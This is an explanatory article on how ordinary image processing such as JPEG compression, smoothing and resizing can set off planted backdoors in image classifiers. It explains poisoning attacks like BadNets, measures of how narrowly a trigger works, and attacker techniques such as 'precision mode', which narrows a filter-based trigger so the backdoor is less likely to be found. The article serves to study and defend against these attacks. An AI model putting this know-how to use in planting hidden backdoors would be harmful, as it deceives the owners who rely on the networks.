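# Unintended activation of neural network backdoors by ordinary input changes

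## Backdoors, triggers and ordinary image processing

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained neural network shows only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. An attacker plants the behaviour and chooses the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The label that the attacker wants for pictures with the trigger is called the target class.

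Pictures rarely reach a classifier as the camera recorded them. A phone saves them as JPEGs, a website shrinks them, and an editing program smooths out the grain. These are ordinary operations, meaning changes people make to an input for legitimate reasons, and some of them activate some backdoors. The network then gives the attacker's answer even though no attacker touched the picture. Whether this can happen depends on how the backdoor got into the network and how the operation changes the pixels.

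### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

A classifier learns from training examples, each a picture with its correct label. An attacker poisons the training set by adding the trigger to some pictures, changing their labels to the target class, and including them in the set. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, so the network learns both to classify ordinary pictures and to return the target class when the trigger is present.

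The experiments in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made the attack well known. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, gave the copies the trigger and a false label, added them to the training set, and retrained a standard network without altering its design. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label.

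On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when the tampered copies made up only 10% of the training set. Later attacks needed fewer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed only 1% in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, using a trigger described below.

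Two numbers summarise results of this sort. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class, so the bright pixel had an ASR of at least 99.91%. The same two measures are still the usual ones in a survey from September 2025, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. In symbols, with f for the network, x for a picture, y for its correct label, T(x) for the picture with the trigger and t for the target class:

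clean accuracy = P[f(x) = y]

ASR = P[f(T(x)) = t]

ASR can be above zero even when a network has no backdoor. If a test set has ten equally common digits and still includes the images that belong to the target class, an accurate network without a backdoor scores about 10% because it classifies those images correctly.

Gu and colleagues then backdoored a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and their poisoned examples were images of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed-limit signs.

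| Network | Accuracy on signs without a sticker | Stop signs with the sticker that it classed as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Backdoor with yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor with picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor with picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a variant of the attack, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons were in the network's last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the picture for local patterns. A backdoor can therefore have a location inside the network.

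The customer's check uses pictures without the trigger, so a backdoored network passes. If those pictures also come straight from a dataset, while the pictures in daily use are resized and compressed first, the check doesn't show whether resizing and compression could activate the backdoor.

A trigger also does not have to be an object in the picture. Abbasi and colleagues list four types of trigger: patches and stickers, faint patterns spread over the whole image, natural attributes such as glasses, and transformations such as a slight warping of the picture. With a transformation, the attacker adds no object, and T(x) is just x after some processing. Such triggers are very similar to the processing that ordinary software routinely applies to images.

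### Spatial frequency

Smoothing and compression are easiest to describe in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from place to place in a picture. Take a row of eight pixels with these brightness values, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

135, 119, 115, 91, 95, 91, 115, 119

The row is the sum of three simpler rows. There is a constant level of 110. There is a slow wave that goes from 20 above that level to 20 below it and back, once across the row. And there is a fast alternation that adds 5 to one pixel and takes 5 from the next, four times over. The slow wave has a low spatial frequency and the alternation has the highest frequency that eight pixels can hold, since no pattern can repeat faster than every two pixels. Without the alternation the row becomes

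130, 124, 110, 96, 90, 96, 110, 124

which is the same gentle dip from light to dark and back, minus the grain.

Any picture can be broken down in this way into waves running across and down it. Broad areas of sky or skin consist mostly of low frequencies, while sharp edges, fine texture and noise require high ones. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) averaged the strength of each frequency across 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and across 1,000 photographs of faces. Low frequencies dominated both sets. They note that the strength of a frequency f in natural images tends to fall as about 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves roughly a quarter of the strength.

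Zeng and colleagues tested a range of triggers, including the white square from BadNets, watermarks, a cartoon blended faintly over the photograph, and near-invisible noise. All of them left strong traces at high frequencies, unlike images without triggers. A small patch leaves these traces because its border is abrupt, while a faint picture laid over an unrelated one leaves them because neighbouring pixels no longer vary together.

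Smoothing and compression mostly remove high frequencies, so they often damage triggers like these rather than imitate them. But they can imitate a trigger that consists of missing detail, such as the one Liu and colleagues built.

### What a low-pass filter removes

A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies of a picture and deletes the rest. The version that Liu and colleagues used has three steps.

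The first is a Fourier transform, which computes how strongly each wave is present. For a greyscale picture of height H and width W, with brightness f(p, q) at row p and column q, the strength of the wave that repeats u times down the picture and v times across it is

F(u, v) = Σ f(p, q) · e^(−2πi(up/H + vq/W))

with the sum running over all pixels. The exponential is shorthand for a pair of sine and cosine waves. The result is a grid of numbers as large as the picture, arranged so that the lowest frequencies sit in the middle.

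The filter then makes a mask, a grid with ones within a radius r of the centre and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies the frequency grid by this mask, which leaves frequencies within the radius unchanged and sets all others to zero. Finally, it transforms the result back into a picture. For colour pictures, the filter does this separately for red, green and blue.

A small r blurs the picture, while a large r leaves it almost unchanged. The largest radius is half the side of the image, or 16 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. As in the row of eight, the shortest wave repeats every two pixels, so it repeats 16 times across 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues treat the filter as having no effect at that radius.

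Whether a pattern is removed therefore depends only on its frequency. Bold, fine stripes disappear as completely as faint noise of the same frequency, and everything below the cut-off keeps its full strength. Other ways of smoothing a picture, such as averaging each pixel with its neighbours, also weaken high frequencies, but most do so gradually, without a sharp cut-off.

### What JPEG removes

JPEG is the most widely used format for photographs, and saving a picture in it normally changes the pixels for good. The usual procedure goes like this:

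1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It then usually stores the colour channels at half the resolution in each direction, because the eye is less sensitive to fine colour detail than to fine brightness detail.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from each value, which centres the values on zero.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each block. This is a close relative of the Fourier transform, and it turns the 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients: one for the average level of the block and 63 for waves of increasing frequency.
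4. It divides each coefficient by the matching entry in a quantisation table, also 8 by 8, and rounds to the nearest whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

To open the file, a decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the table entries and reverses the transform, but it can't recover the remainders lost in step 4. In one block of a photograph, for example, the average-level coefficient is 235.6 and its table entry is 16. Division gives 14.7, which rounds to 15, so the decoder gets back 240. A weaker coefficient of 5.2, also with an entry of 16, gives 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the decoded block no longer contains that wave. In total, 58 of the block's 64 coefficients become zero.

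Table entries tend to grow with frequency. In a common table for brightness, the entry is 16 for the average level and 99 for the fastest diagonal wave, so a coefficient for that wave is rounded to zero if it is below about 50. The JPEG standard leaves the choice of table open. *Information Technology* (1992), the text of the standard published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, provides two tables only as examples and states that halving their entries usually produces a picture nearly indistinguishable from the original.

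The quality factor in a "save as" dialogue, typically a number up to 100, controls the size of the entries in the quantization tables. In the free library that much software uses, 50 corresponds to the standard's example tables, and higher values mean smaller entries and less loss. The standard doesn't define this scale, so "quality 75" may mean different things in different programs, which can make experiments on compressed images harder to repeat.

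JPEG and the low-pass filter both preserve low frequencies better than high ones, but they differ in ways that a trigger could depend on. JPEG removes a wave when it is weak relative to its entry in the quantization table, so strong fine stripes can survive while faint ones vanish. It also blurs colour more than brightness. At low quality settings, JPEG adds features that the original picture lacked. These include ripples beside sharp edges and small steps along the borders between the eight-pixel-wide blocks, which it compresses separately.

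### What counts as unintended activation

An activation is unintended when three conditions hold together:

1. The network has a backdoor.
2. Nobody applied the trigger to the input in order to attack.
3. The output moves to the target class because of the backdoor.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. If a network classifies a compressed stop sign as a speed-limit sign, that alone is not proof, because compression can cause errors in any network. Researchers usually address this by testing the same processed images on a clean network, which is trained in the same way but without poisoning.

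Gu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their yellow sticker, using a version of the attack that aimed at a random wrong label rather than one fixed target class. The sticker cut the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3% and the clean network's from 90.0% to 82.0%. Roughly 8 of the 85 points that the backdoored network lost are therefore errors that a sticker on the sign would cause in any network, and the backdoor accounts for the rest. Researchers who know which neurons serve the backdoor could also check whether those neurons became active, but the owner of a suspect network does not normally know this.

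Unintended activation happens in two quite different situations.

One is innocent use. The attacker chose an ordinary operation as the trigger, and a user performs the operation with no idea of what it does. The low-pass filter of Liu and colleagues is an example. They took 1% of the training images, filtered them at a chosen radius and gave them the target class. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was close to 100% for every trigger radius up to 12, and clean accuracy stayed around 87%. They then tested each network with all the other radii and found that radii close to the chosen one also set off the backdoor, unless they added further training to prevent it. What worried them was secrecy, because a backdoor that responds to a whole range of settings is easier to stumble upon. They did not study innocent users. Still, it follows from their result that someone who smooths a photograph to get rid of grain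 need not hit the attacker's exact setting. (Strictly speaking, a filter of radius 9 is not the trigger if the attacker chose 10. The operation is the one the attacker chose, though, so it makes sense to count this as innocent use.)

In the other situation, the attacker chose a different trigger, perhaps a patch or a faint pattern, but an ordinary operation happens to produce a feature similar enough to it to set off the backdoor. Such a feature is a fuzzy trigger. JPEG compression has set off backdoors in this way, even though their makers did not intend compression to be a trigger.

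When people innocently perform the operation that serves as the trigger, the reason the backdoor responds is clear, and the open question is how often they perform it. When an ordinary change merely resembles the trigger, only an experiment can show whether the backdoor responds. Some triggers are hard to resemble by accident. Before planting their bright pixel, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in all the unmodified digits, so that no ordinary image would contain the trigger. Smoothing such an image will not put a bright pixel in the dark corner either. Ordinary processing can more easily resemble a trigger made of blur or coarse colour.

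### What does not count

People most often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, often invisible change that makes a network misclassify them. This can happen in a network without a backdoor, and Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. Someone normally has to search for the change, using the network's responses as a guide. An unintended activation involves no search and can happen only in a network with a backdoor.

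Plain errors on degraded images fail the third condition. They are common. The clean network lost eight points, and for speed-limit signs the loss was about twice as large, from 88.3% to 72.6%. Plain errors will sometimes scatter over all the labels while backdoor errors concentrate in the target class, but a clean network may also favour one label when images are blurry. If that label is the target class, a concentration of errors there doesn't by itself show that a backdoor caused them, so the clean network is needed as a comparison.

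In unintended activation, the input changes while the network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. A change to the weights can also activate a backdoor, even if the input stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a network looks harmless until a single bit flips in the memory that holds its weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, also changes the weights, and an attacker might prepare a network so that fine-tuning activates the backdoor.

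*BadNets* describes a backdoor that survived fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of signs correctly without the sticker and 61.6% with it. When they did the same with a network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

Some cases meet the definition without being clear examples of it. Suppose an attacker trains a face-recognition network to identify anyone wearing thick black glasses as a certain employee with access to the building. A short-sighted visitor walks up to the camera in her own thick black glasses, and the door opens. This meets all three conditions: the network has a backdoor, the backdoor caused the output, and she did not put her glasses on to attack anything. But no software processed her picture in any unusual way, and the attacker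 may have chosen glasses because so many strangers wear them. In that case, the attacker intended such mistakes, even though the visitor had no part in the plan.

It seems best to count this case as unintended, because the second condition concerns whoever handled the input, not whoever trained the network. The classification therefore depends on facts outside the picture. If the attacker had handed her the glasses at the entrance, the camera would have recorded the same face and the network would have produced the same output, but the case would have counted as an attack.

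## Why a backdoor responds to more than its trigger

A poisoned training set contains ordinary pictures with correct labels and pictures with the full trigger and the target label. It usually contains almost no intermediate cases, such as half a sticker or a barely visible watermark, so the labels don't specify how the network should treat them. Training tends to produce a backdoor that responds to a simple cue and a wide range of variations on it, so inputs without the full trigger can also activate it.

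### A cue with a wide margin

Suppose the network computes a single number from each picture, a cue score, which measures how strongly the picture resembles the triggered ones. Clean training pictures score between 0 and 1, and triggered ones score between 9 and 10. A threshold anywhere between 1 and 9 sorts all the training pictures correctly. Say that training puts it at 5, so that the network returns the target class for any score above 5. Three new pictures arrive:

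| Picture | Cue score | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A photograph straight from the camera | 0.6 | Correct label |
| A photograph with a faded copy of the trigger | 6.8 | Target class |
| A photograph without a trigger, after an ordinary operation | 5.4 | Target class |

The third picture causes an unintended activation. Its score is well below that of any triggered picture in the training set, but still above the threshold.

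A real network combines thousands of internal values, and the boundary between two labels is a complicated surface. A simpler model, in which the boundary is a point on a line, still predicts much of what experiments have found.

One reason a backdoor responds to variations on its trigger is that triggers are easy to learn. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *BELT* that attackers tend to choose strong, fixed patterns, which a network learns more readily than the many features that distinguish a cat from a dog. The network then recognises altered versions of those patterns too. This helps the attacker, who wants a trigger such as a sticker to work in bad light and from an odd angle.

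A backdoor also responds to more than its trigger because a network is a continuous function, so its scores can't jump when the input changes by a tiny amount. If the network confidently gives the target class to one triggered picture, it must also give that class to all pictures within some distance of it. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) use this in *Gradient Shaping* to argue that any neural network backdoor must tolerate some change to its trigger. The argument doesn't establish how large that distance is. It has to be measured, because it could be far too small to matter in practice.

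### Measuring how narrow a backdoor is

Qiu and colleagues defined the terms needed for such a measurement. Here, t denotes the pixel values of the attacker's trigger and δ denotes a change to them.

- A perturbed trigger is t′ = t + δ, where δ is any change other than zero.
- A fuzzy trigger is a perturbed trigger that still works: the network gives a picture with t′ the same label as the picture with t. If the label differs, t′ is an ineffective trigger. (This applies only to pictures that the network does not assign to the target class anyway.)
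- The trigger upper bound is the size of the largest change found in any fuzzy trigger, written ‖δ_max‖. No perturbed trigger with a larger change sets off the backdoor.

To get the size of a change, they square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. A big patch can undergo a bigger change than a small one, so the upper bound alone doesn't allow a comparison between triggers. Exclusivity corrects for this:

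exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min) · √N)

Here ‖δ_b‖ is the size of the largest change that the pixel values permit, in which every pixel moves to the farther end of its allowed range. That range runs from t_min to t_max, and N is the number of pixels in the trigger.

An exclusivity of 0 means that the backdoor still works after some change of the greatest possible size. A value close to 1 means that it responds to almost nothing except the exact trigger.

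Between those ends, a small difference in the largest working change can make a large difference in exclusivity. A greyscale patch of 6 by 6 pixels with values from 0 to 1 has an exponent of 6. If the largest working change is half the greatest possible one, exclusivity is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.98. If it is nine tenths, exclusivity is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47. A backdoor can therefore score 0.98 and still tolerate quite a large alteration. For two of the backdoors that Qiu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the largest working change was 7.76 at an exclusivity of 0 and 6.36 at an exclusivity of 0.87, a difference of 18%.

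Researchers cannot compute exactly how much a trigger can change and still activate the backdoor, so they search for the largest such change. For each of 100 triggered pictures, an optimisation program alters the trigger as much as it can while the network still returns the target class. The backdoor's exclusivity is the average over the 100 results. A weak search misses large changes that would have worked, so the backdoor appears to respond to a narrower range of triggers than it does. For the same backdoor, a simpler version of the program found a largest change of 5.13, while the full version found 7.76.

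They measured four existing attacks, all with an ASR above 99%. Each dataset had its own network design.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Patch of random pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Blended | Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| IAD | Visible pattern, different for each picture | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
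| ISSBA | Near-invisible noise, different for each picture | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Triggers that differ from picture to picture scored higher than fixed ones on all three datasets. Qiu and colleagues attribute ISSBA's high scores to this variation and to its tiny pixel changes. The second reason is doubtful, because a narrow range of pixel values shrinks the exponent in their formula, which lowers the score for the same ratio. The jump on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, is also hard to interpret because the network design, picture size and number of classes all changed together.

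The zeros mean that a search with full access to the network found one very large change that still worked. They don't prove that almost anything sets off a BadNets backdoor. An ordinary operation makes its change without searching for one that works, and even a small change may be in a direction that breaks the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network and applied standard image corruptions to triggered pictures at five levels of severity. Under JPEG compression, the ASR was 71.4% at the mildest level and 39.2% at the harshest. At the harshest level, it was 74.6% for brightness changes but only 6.9% for contrast changes. This network differs from the ones in the table, but the results suggest that the kind of change can matter more than its severity.

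An attacker can also raise exclusivity considerably with little loss of ASR, so the table, which describes older attacks in their usual form, may not apply to newer ones.

### Tolerance of noise

Zhu and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a trigger's pixels that makes the network give a different label. They call the size of this change, averaged over many triggered pictures, the trigger effective radius. For a single picture, any change smaller than its own radius leaves the backdoor working, and any change larger than its upper bound disables it. Between those two sizes, the result depends on the direction of the change.

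They measured the radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using two network designs, and compared it with the main task's radius, the smallest change that alters the label of a clean picture. Backdoors often tolerated more change than the main task did. For BadNets, the trigger's radius was always much larger. (They state the reverse in one sentence elsewhere in the paper, but the surrounding argument works only if the trigger's radius is larger, so that sentence is probably a mistake.) They attribute the result to the simplicity of triggers such as geometric shapes.

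Qiu and colleagues found similar evidence when they added random noise to pictures from CIFAR-10. As they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 0.05, clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%, while the ASR fell only from 99.98% to 90.54%. Even though this backdoor was near the narrow end of the scale, with an exclusivity of 0.85, it withstood noise that badly damaged ordinary classification.

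Blurring or compressing a picture weakens the evidence for its correct label. If the backdoor's cue survives better than that evidence, a cue too weak to decide the label of a sharp picture might decide it for a degraded one. Unintended activation could then be more likely than one would expect from the margin alone. Neither group tested this, and both measured only pictures that already contained a trigger.

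### Stronger and weaker versions of the trigger

In the cue score example, a triggered picture already scores above the threshold of 5, so raising its score should leave the backdoor working, while lowering it below 5 should make the backdoor fail. Exclusivity can't test this prediction because it doesn't account for the direction of the change.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this on a large scale in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They took seven attacks whose triggers have an adjustable strength, such as the opacity of an overlaid cartoon or the size of a patch. They trained a separate network for each strength, then tested every network at every strength. Most of the networks used ResNet-18, a standard design. They poisoned 5% of the training set for three of the four datasets and 10% for the fourth.

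One CIFAR-10 network was trained with a cartoon as the trigger, at an opacity of 0.3, and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.89% at that opacity. The ASR was still 95.46% at an opacity of 0.25, but fell to 56.20% at 0.2 and 14.42% at 0.15, not far above the 10% expected from a network without a backdoor. When a network was trained with the cartoon at an opacity of 0.1, the ASR instead rose away from the training opacity, from 89.85% at 0.1 to 99.98% at 0.3.

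So the backdoors mostly still worked with a stronger trigger and stopped working with a weaker one, as a threshold would predict. The comparison between the two networks also matters for accidental activation, because a backdoor trained with a fainter trigger needs a lower threshold. In the example, triggered pictures might score 4 instead of 9, and an innocent picture would then need a lower score to set off the backdoor. Attackers like faint triggers because people don't notice them, but they can't make the trigger arbitrarily faint, since at an opacity of 0.01 the network barely learned the backdoor.

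The prediction fails for some patches. On a set of face photographs, a network that learned a flower patch 8 pixels wide had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.84% at that width but only 37.23% at 12 pixels, compared with about 28% for an ineffective patch. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. A larger flower covers more of the picture but does not necessarily produce more of the cue the network learned.

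The researchers also tried stickers of different sizes and sheets of translucent pink plastic as physical triggers, on networks that had learned their triggers from digitally edited pictures. The backdoors responded when the sticker was larger or the plastic more opaque than the trigger in training, and failed when the sticker was smaller or the plastic fainter. Success rates were lower overall than with edited pictures.

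The most relevant of the seven triggers is JPEG compression itself. The attacker saves the poisoned pictures at a chosen quality, without adding a pattern. A lower quality factor removes more detail, which makes the trigger stronger. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, rounded to whole percentages.

| Quality in training | Used at 90 | Used at 70 | Used at 50 | Used at 30 | Used at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
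| 90 | 14% | 15% | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| 80 | 46% | 91% | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| 50 | 29% | 86% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 11% | 23% | 41% | 66% | 93% |

If the attacker chose an image quality setting of 50 as the trigger, a user who happens to save a picture at 70 activates the backdoor in 86% of cases. If the attacker chose 80, a user who saves at 90 gets the target class 46% of the time. If the attacker chose 10, saving at 90 is safe.

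This table has no clean network to show how often plain errors occur, but the top row is a rough substitute. That network was trained with the same kind of poisoning but hardly learned the backdoor, because compression at quality 90 changes the pictures so little. Its rate never went above 19%, so compression errors alone are unlikely to explain rates of 80% or 90%.

The attack worked much less well on other datasets. With a training quality of 50, the ASR at that quality was 28% for the handwritten digits of MNIST and under 2% for German traffic signs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the original pictures, which compression changes too little for the network to learn from. But when they compressed the digits further, to a quality of 10, the ASR rose to 81%, so harsh compression by a user would activate that backdoor far more reliably than the attacker's own trigger.

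### Triggers absent from training

In all these tests, the trigger used was a stronger or weaker form of the training trigger. In *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, preprint, July 2026), the attacker instead poisons the training set with one trigger and later attacks with a family of other triggers that did not appear in training.

The experiments covered 25 combinations of dataset and network design, each with three different proportions of poisoned data. With only 0.5% of the training set poisoned, triggers not seen in training had an average attack success rate of at least 90.0% in every combination. With 1% poisoned, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the target class to 99.5% of images with the original trigger and 97.1% of images with unseen triggers.

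A margin argument explains how this can happen. Just before it chooses a label, a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes a score for each label from that list. Suppose that the target class leads its nearest rival by γ for a typical picture with the original trigger. Suppose also that moving the representation by a distance d changes any label's score by at most L · d, where L is a constant. A new trigger that moves the representation by d can then cost the target class at most L · d and can give its rival at most the same amount. The lead is still at least

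γ − 2 · L · d

which is positive as long as d is smaller than γ / (2L). With a lead of 6 and an L of 1.5, every trigger within a distance of 2 works. (In the full version, d also allows for how much individual pictures scatter around the typical one.) A larger lead means a wider margin, and some triggers beyond the guaranteed distance may work too.

The distance in this argument is between representations, so two triggers can look quite different as pixels and still have similar representations. Conversely, a pattern that looks like the trigger may have a distant representation and fail to activate the backdoor.

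Two comparisons in the study are more informative about unintended activation than the 97.1% figure, which came from triggers the attacker had selected to suit the backdoor. When Feng and colleagues drew variations at random from the same restricted family of patterns, the average ASR was 75.0%. When they drew variations from outside that family, it was 10.1%, which they describe as close to chance. Patterns with the right structure were therefore enough to activate the backdoor in most cases, while unrelated patterns had practically no effect. None of the patterns came from an ordinary operation, so the study doesn't measure how often such an operation would produce the right structure.

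### Pictures that never had a trigger

These findings may not extend to ordinary photographs. A fuzzy trigger is by definition an altered trigger, and the experiments with patches and patterns started from a trigger and changed it. A photograph that never contained a trigger could be far from every fuzzy trigger, however many there are.

The definition itself gives the objection little support. It places no limit on how far a fuzzy trigger may be from the original. A BadNets attacker pastes a patch over the pixels in the corner of a picture, and whatever a clean photograph has in that corner can be written as the trigger plus some change δ. Formally, then, every photograph contains a perturbed trigger. Nearly all of these perturbed triggers fail to activate the backdoor. The BadNets network with an exclusivity of 0 on CIFAR-10 still classified 93.17% of clean pictures correctly. The outcome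 depends on whether the picture produces the cue that the network learned.

The objection is still a good one in practice for cues made by adding a pattern. An ordinary operation would have to create the pattern, or something with the same effect inside the network, in a picture that lacks it. Smoothing a photograph, for example, does not add a cartoon to it. The 10.1% for unrelated patterns in *Lilith* suggests that an equivalent effect rarely arises by chance.

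A cue made by removing detail is easier to produce by accident than an added pattern, because almost any sharp photograph has detail to lose. Any operation that removes enough of the same detail moves the picture towards the triggered ones, and the attacker's own operation at the same setting produces an identical result. The JPEG backdoors of Lin and colleagues work this way, as does the low-pass filter backdoor of Liu and colleagues, which neighbouring filter radii also activate. In the example with the cue score, an ordinary operation that raises a photograph's score from 0.6 to 5.4 is much more likely to remove detail than to happen to add a pattern.

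Even here, activation depends on the picture and on exactly what the network learned. A picture with little detail may change too little to cross the threshold, which would explain the weak results on digits and traffic signs.

JPEG also complicates the distinction, because at low quality it adds ripples and block edges as well as removing fine detail. A network trained on heavily compressed pictures might have learned to respond to the block edges. In that case, a blurring filter would probably not activate the backdoor, because it removes detail without creating blocks. If the network had instead learned to respond to the missing detail, blurring or shrinking the picture might activate it. Lin and colleagues varied only the quality factor for this trigger, so their results fit both explanations. Testing the same networks on blurred clean pictures would help to distinguish them.

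## Low-pass filtering that sets off a backdoor

A low-pass filter removes fine detail from a picture without pasting anything onto it, so it is a good way to test whether missing detail alone can act as a trigger. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2023, and theirs is still the most direct experiment on whether a backdoor planted with one strength of smoothing also responds to other strengths.

### Four datasets with 1% poisoning

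As in the BadNets scenario, the attacker is the outside party that trains the network. Liu and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They sorted the faces into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes (heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile). In each dataset, they filtered 1% of the training pictures and gave them the target label.

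| Dataset | Picture width in pixels | Clean accuracy | ASR | Largest workable radius | Maximum radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 28 | 99.37% | 99.78% | 12 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 87.74% | 97.10% | 12 | 16 |
| German traffic signs | 32 | 98.47% | 98.27% | 13 | 16 |
| CelebA | 64 | 77.92% | 99.62% | 25 | 32 |

A larger radius means a milder filter, so the largest workable radius gives the mildest smoothing that still served as a trigger without reducing ASR or clean accuracy. This radius is between 75% and 86% of the maximum in all four datasets, so the attacker does not need to blur the pictures heavily.

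A circular mask of radius 12 keeps about 44% of the positions on the 32 by 32 frequency grid of a CIFAR-10 picture, but photographs have little of their content in the other 56%. Liu and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.9 decibels between the original and filtered pictures, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255. Someone who smoothed a photograph this much would probably notice nothing odd.

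*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) splits pictures at a chosen radius in the same way and argues that image classifiers use the high-frequency part, much of which people overlook. A network that already relies on that part can learn to respond to its absence.

### Twelve networks and every radius

The central experiment used twelve CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different trigger radius and 1% poisoning. Liu and colleagues tested each network on images filtered at every radius, not just the one used to train it, and recorded the attack success rate (ASR) at each.

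They present the results as a heat map, with a row for each trigger radius, a column for each test radius, and colour depth showing the ASR. The ASR is high on the diagonal, where the two radii match, and also at neighbouring radii, so the backdoors don't respond only to their exact triggers. The text gives no exact values away from the diagonal, so the experiment doesn't establish how quickly the effect fades with distance. The JPEG experiment of Lin and colleagues is more informative on that point because they report numbers.

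A filter of radius 11 removes everything that a filter of radius 12 removes, plus a thin ring of slightly lower frequencies. If the network had simply learned to respond to missing detail, every smaller radius should also set off the backdoor, because it removes more detail, while larger radii should gradually stop working. But Liu and colleagues describe a range around the chosen radius, which may mean that much smaller radii fail too. That would suggest that the network responds to a more specific cue than missing detail. Perhaps the middle frequencies must also look intact.

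### Training that narrows the response

To narrow the response, Liu and colleagues added a step called precision mode. It adds correctly labelled pictures, filtered at radii near the trigger radius, to the poisoned training set. If the trigger radius is 10 and the neighbourhood extends 2 in each direction, for instance, these extra pictures have radii of 8, 9, 11 or 12. A poisoned training set usually lacks these intermediate cases, and training with them penalises the network for treating a nearby radius as the trigger.

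With this addition, the high rates on the heat map were confined to the attacker's own radius, and the ASR there fell slightly. Liu and colleagues tuned the width of the neighbourhood separately for each trigger radius to improve results, but they do not list the widths, so it is hard to judge how much tuning the method needs. Their step-by-step description of the attack includes the extra pictures as standard, so the figures in the table above may come from narrowed networks, although the paper is unclear on this.

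An attacker can thus make accidental discovery less likely, at least with other settings of the same filter. This may not work for a different kind of smoothing, because the extra pictures contain no examples of it.

### Resizing as an accidental filter

Far more people resize their photographs than run a Fourier filter on them. Suppose someone shrinks a picture from 32×32 pixels to 24×24 and later enlarges it back to 32×32.

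A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, so a picture 32 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 16 cycles across its width, while one 24 pixels wide can hold only up to 12.

What happens to them depends on the software. If it merely picks 24 evenly spaced values from the row, a wave of 14 cycles turns into a different wave. Its value at the new pixel number k is

cos(2π · 14k/24) = cos(2πk − 2π · 10k/24) = cos(2π · 10k/24)

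which is exactly the value of a wave of 10 cycles. Engineers call this aliasing. Careful software prevents it by removing the waves above 12 cycles before it picks the values. When the picture is later enlarged, the software fills in new pixels between the old ones, ideally without creating any new waves. The result has 32 pixels in each direction again, but nothing in it repeats more than 12 times across or down.

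That makes it resemble the output of a radius-12 filter. By the same reasoning, shrinking to 20 pixels corresponds to a radius of 10, and shrinking to 16 pixels to a radius of 8.

The match isn't perfect. Resizing treats rows and columns separately, so it keeps every wave with at most 12 cycles across and at most 12 down, which is a square on the frequency grid. A circular filter keeps only the waves within a distance of 12 from the centre:

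u² + v² ≤ 12²

Resizing to 24 pixels is somewhat milder than a circular filter of radius 12 because it keeps a square of frequencies, including corners that lie outside the circle. For example, a diagonal wave with 10 cycles in each direction lies √200, or about 14.1, from the center, so the circular filter removes it but resizing keeps it. Such corner waves make up about a fifth of what resizing keeps. A circle with the same area as the square would have a radius of about 13.5.

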